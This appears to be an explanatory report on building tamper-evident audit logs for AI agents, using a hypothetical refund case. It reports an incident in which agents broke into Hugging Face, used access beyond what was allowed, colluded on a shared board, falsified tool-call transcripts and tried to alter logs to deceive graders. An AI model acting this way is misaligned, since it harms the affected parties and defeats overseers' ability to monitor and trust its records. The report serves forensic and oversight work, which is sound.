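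*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026. A companion European standard, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage and open for comment. The European standard matters legally because standards of this kind can create a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume a company that follows one has met the corresponding duty. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, already refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but lists the European version as a final draft. The year in the title suggests that the international text is complete or nearly so, but does not establish that ISO has published it.

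### Should the record include the chain of thought?

Monitors read an agent's chain of thought for signs of a forbidden plan, and an investigator could do the same. But Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its answer.

The refund agent gave its reason as "price plus compensation owed". This might be accurate, or the model might have produced $249 for some other reason and then written a plausible explanation. An investigator can test the explanation by rerunning the case with a fake payment tool, perhaps 20 times with the courier's report and 20 times without it, because a model's choices vary between runs. If the agent requests $249 in 17 of the runs with the report and in none of the runs without it, the report almost certainly caused the extra $100.

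The rerun has to start before 10:09, because by then the summary contained the $249 and removing the report might change nothing. The rerun also requires the complete inputs, the same model version and the same settings. Ezell and colleagues list seeds, temperature and access to the model mainly for such reruns. If a shop rents its model, the developer may have retired the version involved by the time the shop investigates, which is a good reason to investigate promptly.

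The chain of thought is therefore worth keeping for an agent that handles money, as a source of explanations to test. The entry should label it as text the model produced, so that nobody later mistakes it for a finding. Sharif's format keeps only a digest of the reasoning, which lets an investigator confirm that a copy is genuine only if somebody has kept one. If the developer withholds the reasoning, the entry should mark it as withheld, because an empty field could also mean that the model wrote none.

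### Limiting personal data, secrets and storage

A complete record of the refund contains the customer's messages, purchases and perhaps address, and anyone who breaks into the log gets all of it. The shop can reduce this risk by splitting the record in two. The main log, which many employees can search, holds times, identifiers, amounts, verdicts and digests. The messages, documents and reasoning go in a protected store, where investigators can open a case only with a recorded reason. Sharif similarly requires raw data to be kept in a separate system with its own access controls.

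Some data should not enter either part. An investigator usually needs only the last four digits of a card number, so the full number should be left out. Passwords and access keys should also be left out, but the log should include a key's identifier so that investigators know which key the agent used. If an agent reads a secret by mistake, the recording software can replace it with a marker, using the same marker each time that secret appears. If the agent then sends the secret to an outside server, an investigator can see that it did so without learning the secret.

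Staff also need some protection. Sharif recommends recording a pseudonym or role for anyone who overrides an agent. If the shop has six duty managers, a role alone is too vague, so the refund record uses "duty manager 2" and a separate list links that number to a name.

As with signed receipts for single answers, someone could recover short content from its digest by guessing. A refund of up to $10,000 has only a million possible amounts, which a computer could try within seconds. To prevent this, the shop can add a long random value to the content before computing the digest and keep that value in the protected store.

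Random values also help when a customer uses the right under EU data-protection law to have personal data erased. Sharif replaces the erased entry with a tombstone, which keeps the entry's identifier, time and place in the sequence. Preferably, the tombstone also keeps a digest of the erased content, so that others can still verify that the content existed. If the content was short and had no random value, anybody could recover it from the digest by guessing. If the shop deletes the random value along with the content, guessing no longer works, but the shop can't check a copy that the customer produces later. Before deleting anything, the shop has to decide whether preventing guessing matters more than being able to check such a copy.

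The main log needs little storage. Sharif estimates that an entry with optional fields takes 800 to 2,000 bytes, and that an agent producing 10,000 entries a day needs 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year. Full inputs take far more space, mostly because they repeat. If the system prompt and returns policy come to 40 kilobytes and the model answers 400,000 calls a day, saving them with every call takes 16 gigabytes a day. Saving them once and putting a 32-byte digest in each entry takes about 13 megabytes a day.

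The shop can also keep some records longer than others. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a standard period, which the operator extends if an investigation begins, and setting longer periods for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. With a 14-day limit, the shop would have deleted the courier's report a week before the finance department asked about it. It should keep refund records at least until customers can no longer dispute the payment and its own accounting cycle has ended. It can delete conversations in which the agent only gave the opening hours much sooner.

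A company can keep a complete record without showing all of it to everyone. Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what the company retains for investigators. The report would identify the exact model and system version, describe the tools, and include the relevant log entries with private details removed. The company would keep the rest available to investigators on request. In the refund case, the shop could give the customer the messages, amounts and times, but withhold the manager's identity and the filter's threshold, since knowing the threshold would help someone write a document that scores just below it.

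## How can others know that the record is complete and unaltered?

The shop that keeps the record of the disputed $249 refund is also a party to the dispute. Before relying on that record, a customer or an auditor needs to know that nobody has changed or removed an entry and that the shop's systems recorded every action. Someone could change the approved amount to $149, delete the duty manager's approval, or send a refund by a route that the systems don't record. Cryptography can expose a changed or deleted entry, but not an action that was never recorded.

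Agent platforms may not offer even the cryptographic part. In *Can You Prove Your Log Wasn't Edited?*, arksher reports checking several platforms and finding none that could show whether someone had edited its log. This is weak evidence, because the post does not name the platforms and arksher publishes his own logging tool.

### A chain of four entries

Sharif's proposed log format is a hash chain, in which every entry includes the digest of the entry before it. The table shows four entries from the refund, with invented digests shortened to four characters.

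| Entry | Content | Digest of previous entry | Digest of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permission check refuses $249 | none | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Duty manager 2 approves $249 | 3fa1 | 8c20 |
| 3 | Gateway sends $249 to the card | 8c20 | d57e |
| 4 | Agent replies to the customer | d57e | 61b9 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "approves $149". Its digest becomes, say, e402, but entry 3 still contains 8c20, so anyone who recomputes the digests finds a mismatch. The forger can put e402 into entry 3, but that changes entry 3's digest and causes a mismatch at entry 4. If the forger corrects entry 4 too, the chain is consistent again, and the only sign of the change is that the last digest is no longer 61b9.

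An operator that holds the whole chain can therefore rebuild it quickly, even with a million entries. Signing each entry doesn't help if the operator also holds the signing key.

Deleting entry 2 leaves entry 3 with a digest that matches no remaining entry. But deleting entry 4 leaves no mismatch, because no later entry refers to it. Sharif's format therefore ends each session with a closing entry that contains a digest computed from the whole chain and, preferably, the number of entries. A session without a closing entry counts as interrupted. But because each session has its own chain, someone could delete an entire session without affecting the others. The shop can prevent this by recording every session's closing digest in one continuous log.

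When the shop lawfully erases an entry and puts a tombstone in its place, the digest in the next entry no longer matches. Sharif has the tombstone keep the original entry's digest so that a verifier can accept the break. A dishonest operator could use this to remove an awkward entry and call it a privacy request, but the tombstone's position is visible, so an auditor can ask to see the request.

### Signed log heads and outside witnesses

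The shop can commit itself to the chain by signing the last digest together with the time and the number of entries. It sends this signed log head to a witness, an outside party that stores it. If the shop later rebuilds the chain, the new last digest will not match the 61b9 that the witness holds, and the shop's signature will prove that it had committed to a different log. The witness never needs to see a customer's messages.

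The shop can still rewrite anything it has entered since it last sent a head. If it sends one every hour on the hour, it has 43 minutes to alter an approval given at 10:17. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) prevents this by having the keeper sign a new head for every entry. Whoever submitted the entry must pass the head to auditors immediately, because the submitter might later help the keeper change the entry.

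Witnesses also limit what an intruder can do. If someone takes over the shop's log server on Tuesday, witnesses can still use the heads they received on Monday to detect changes to Monday's entries, but anything the server records after the takeover may be false. Witnesses also cannot recover lost data. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop a dishonest keeper from destroying records in its custody, so the shop's auditors would need copies stored elsewhere.

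### Proving that one entry is among a million

Checking a hash chain takes a lot of data. To confirm that this month's head extends last month's, an auditor needs every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach estimate that using a chain to prove that one entry belongs to a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes. Their prototype needed 3 kilobytes because it used a hash tree, the structure that Tinfoil uses to check model weights.

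Their tree joins the entries' digests in pairs until a single root digest remains, which the keeper signs as the log head. To prove that entry 6 is in a log of eight, the keeper supplies the entry and three digests, and the auditor's software takes these steps:

1. It computes the digest of entry 6 and joins it with the supplied digest of entry 5, which gives the digest for entries 5 and 6.
2. It joins that with the supplied digest for entries 7 and 8, which gives the digest for entries 5 to 8.
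3. It joins that with the supplied digest for entries 1 to 4 and compares the result with the signed head.

Each further digest doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty digests are therefore enough for 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries, and take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The shop can prove to a customer that her refund is in the log without showing her anyone else's.

A similar proof shows that the keeper has only added entries to the end of the log. Suppose an auditor holds a head from when the log had three entries and another from when it had seven. The keeper sends five digests: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. The auditor's software recomputes the old head from the first two and the new head from all five. If both match, the first three entries are unchanged, and the auditor can discard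 the old head.

Investigators often want a list, such as every refund above $200, instead of a single entry. The keeper could prove that each refund on the list is genuine and still leave one out. Crosby and Wallach solve this by labeling the branches of the tree with summaries that the digests cover. If each branch carries the largest refund beneath it, the keeper can skip a branch only when that figure is $200 or less. Auditors have to check that the keeper computed the summaries correctly. The same method lets a keeper delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. A shop could use this to keep refund records longer than questions about opening hours.

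The computing load should not be an obstacle. The 2009 prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, while the shop's 400,000 model calls a day average fewer than five a second.

Website certificates already have public logs of this kind. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) explains that anyone can watch the logs for certificates issued in error. The logs also issue signed timestamps, and anyone who has seen one can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log's keeper cannot provide that proof, the failure is evidence of a fault or misconduct. A shop could issue similar timestamps with its refunds. However, a shop's private log may have only a few readers, so a false entry is less likely to be noticed than in a public log, where outsiders can read every certificate.

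### A keeper with two versions of the log

A dishonest keeper might maintain two logs, one for the customer and one for the finance department. Each would pass every test described so far, because each is consistent and only grows.

The two readers can expose the deception by comparing their signed heads. Heads that cover the same number of entries should be identical, so any difference proves misconduct. If one head covers more entries, the readers can demand proof that the longer log extends the shorter, which the keeper will be unable to produce. Crosby and Wallach require auditors to exchange heads or the keeper to publish them where everyone sees the same ones. They also assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

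Getting readers to compare heads has been difficult in practice. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) observed in *Think Global, Act Local* that most proposed systems depended on a "gossip" protocol, by which users check that they see the same log. The few such protocols that existed were not suited to near-term deployment and assumed a worldwide set of auditors whom users had to trust blindly.

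Witnesses can also countersign each head. Suppose the shop appoints five witnesses, and customers accept a head only if at least three have signed it. Each witness signs a new head only after receiving proof that it extends the last one that witness signed. Two conflicting heads would need six signatures, so at least one of the five witnesses would have to sign both and break the rule. If customers require four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to break it. The higher requirement makes cheating harder, but two offline witnesses would then be enough to delay new heads.

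### Actions that nobody recorded

If a refund is never logged, the chain stays unbroken and witnesses will countersign the incomplete log. The shop can reduce this risk by putting the recorder in a gateway that is the only path to each tool. The gateway holds the key to the payment system, writes a log entry before it forwards a request, and forwards nothing if it can't write the entry. The agent has no key of its own, so it can't pay anyone without going through the gateway.

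Sharif's draft allows an agent to write its own records when nobody outside has verified its identity. Otherwise, it recommends an independent recorder, such as a gateway, that signs with its own key. Sharif argues that such a recorder has no incentive to omit anything, but the gateway may belong to an operator with reasons to hide the agent's mistakes.

The path also has to actually be the only one, and OpenAI's agents found another through the company's package server. OpenAI has since been adding automated probers that regularly test whether its controls work. A gateway may also record too little about a permitted action. If an agent runs a script, the gateway might record the command that started the script but not the files the script opened.

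Sequence numbers reveal missing entries only if something other than the recorder assigns them. If the recorder numbers entries as it writes them, a payment that bypasses it gets no number and leaves no gap. If the payment system numbers every payment instead, and the log jumps from 5,116 to 5,118, an auditor knows to ask about payment 5,117.

A recorder can also stop working. Sharif requires an agent that resumes after a crash to add an entry about the gap, but a recorder that stays down will add nothing. The shop can have the recorder write a signal every minute, even when no customer is active. If the signals stopped for twelve minutes, unrecorded actions would have been possible during that time. The signals should go in the log that witnesses countersign, so that nobody can fill in missing ones later. A recorder may keep sending signals after losing its connection to the payment system,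 so the shop should also make regular test requests and check that each one appears in the log.

None of this helps if the operator itself wants the log to be incomplete, so an auditor needs records from someone else. Suppose the shop's log contains 411 refunds for one day and the payment processor's statement contains 412. Matching them by payment number might show that 410 refunds are in both, one is only in the log, and two are only on the statement. The refund found only in the log may have failed, while the other two reached customers without being recorded in the log.

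Payments are easy to check against the record because the recipient notices them. When an agent only reads a file, nobody receives anything, but a cloud storage service may keep its own access log. Network records also help, though encryption hides what the agent sent. All of these records are useful only to the extent that the operator could not switch them off or edit them.

Recipients' records were useful in the Hugging Face incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own forensic analysis. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face also found a storage account that OpenAI's agents had used on another service, which further linked the agents to the break-in.

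### Agents that tried to alter their logs

OpenAI reported in August that models in the Hugging Face incident sometimes tried to deceive automated graders by erasing or altering their outputs or message logs. OpenAI observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors.

But an outside investigation the same month, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. Agents had run one command while the transcript showed another. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST".

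The two findings seem to conflict, and neither report explains the difference. OpenAI may mean that no agent changed a log after the recorder had written it. In the 96 transcripts, the recorder seems to have stored its input exactly, but that input was false. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them remained visible. They found no agent that had succeeded in changing earlier entries. But they could not rule out having missed subtler cases, and their search had overlooked some falsified calls that they knew about.

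An operator should store the log where the agent cannot write to it. Some agents found that they could edit log files on their own machines but correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative copy. The operator should also record what happens outside the agent's machine, because a hash chain preserves a false entry as securely as a true one. For a refund, the gateway and the payment processor should report the amount independently of the agent's machine.

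The recorder should also send each entry off the machine as soon as it is written. Many of the transcripts lacked small pieces, often because the agents' machines had been reset. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that ran it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. A daily digest of the board, held by an outside witness, would have shown whether anything posted up to the last digest had been altered.

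### What METR and Redwood could reconstruct

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers. They worked from the message board, which contained about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and from the transcripts, which included the agents' full chains of thought.

They established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had used the board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also revised the apparent motive. The agents' reasoning suggests that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, although their actions alone might suggest that they wanted to steal answers. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they already had a way to produce the required answers. They wrongly believed that a grader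 would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating.

To test whether their data was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they judged that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because parts of some transcripts were missing, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't give much more precise figures, because even if they had traced every message, up to 3% of the total could have been missing.

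The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them and checked the method against the exact times of 20 tool calls that OpenAI retrieved.

OpenAI set the terms of access. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. It could remove any non-public information from the published report and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

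The investigators could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They obtained the much larger collection only on the third visit, after pointing out the limits of the first set. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they had no independently held log heads to check them against.

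The agreed questions also excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's response. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking its claims was outside their task.

### Finding the decisive step

A complete and unaltered log is of little use if nobody can find the entry that matters. In the refund case, that entry is the summary written at 10:09, which dropped the source of the extra $100. A hurried reader might stop at the manager's approval at 10:17.

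In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues measured how well language models can identify the cause of a failure from logs. Their Who&When collection contains failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each failure, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. The best automated method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. Newer models may do better.

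Work on the Hugging Face transcripts suggests that the problem persists. Many were millions of tokens long. If each of the 1,300 had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

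One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They could not rule out deliberate deception, because about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that was reading the evidence.

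An investigator can reduce that last risk by having a model from another developer read the same log. The investigator can measure how much a reader misses by planting known errors in a copy of the log. If the reader finds 40 of 50 planted errors, its recall on errors of that kind is about 80%. Its recall on real errors could be lower, especially if an agent tried to hide them.
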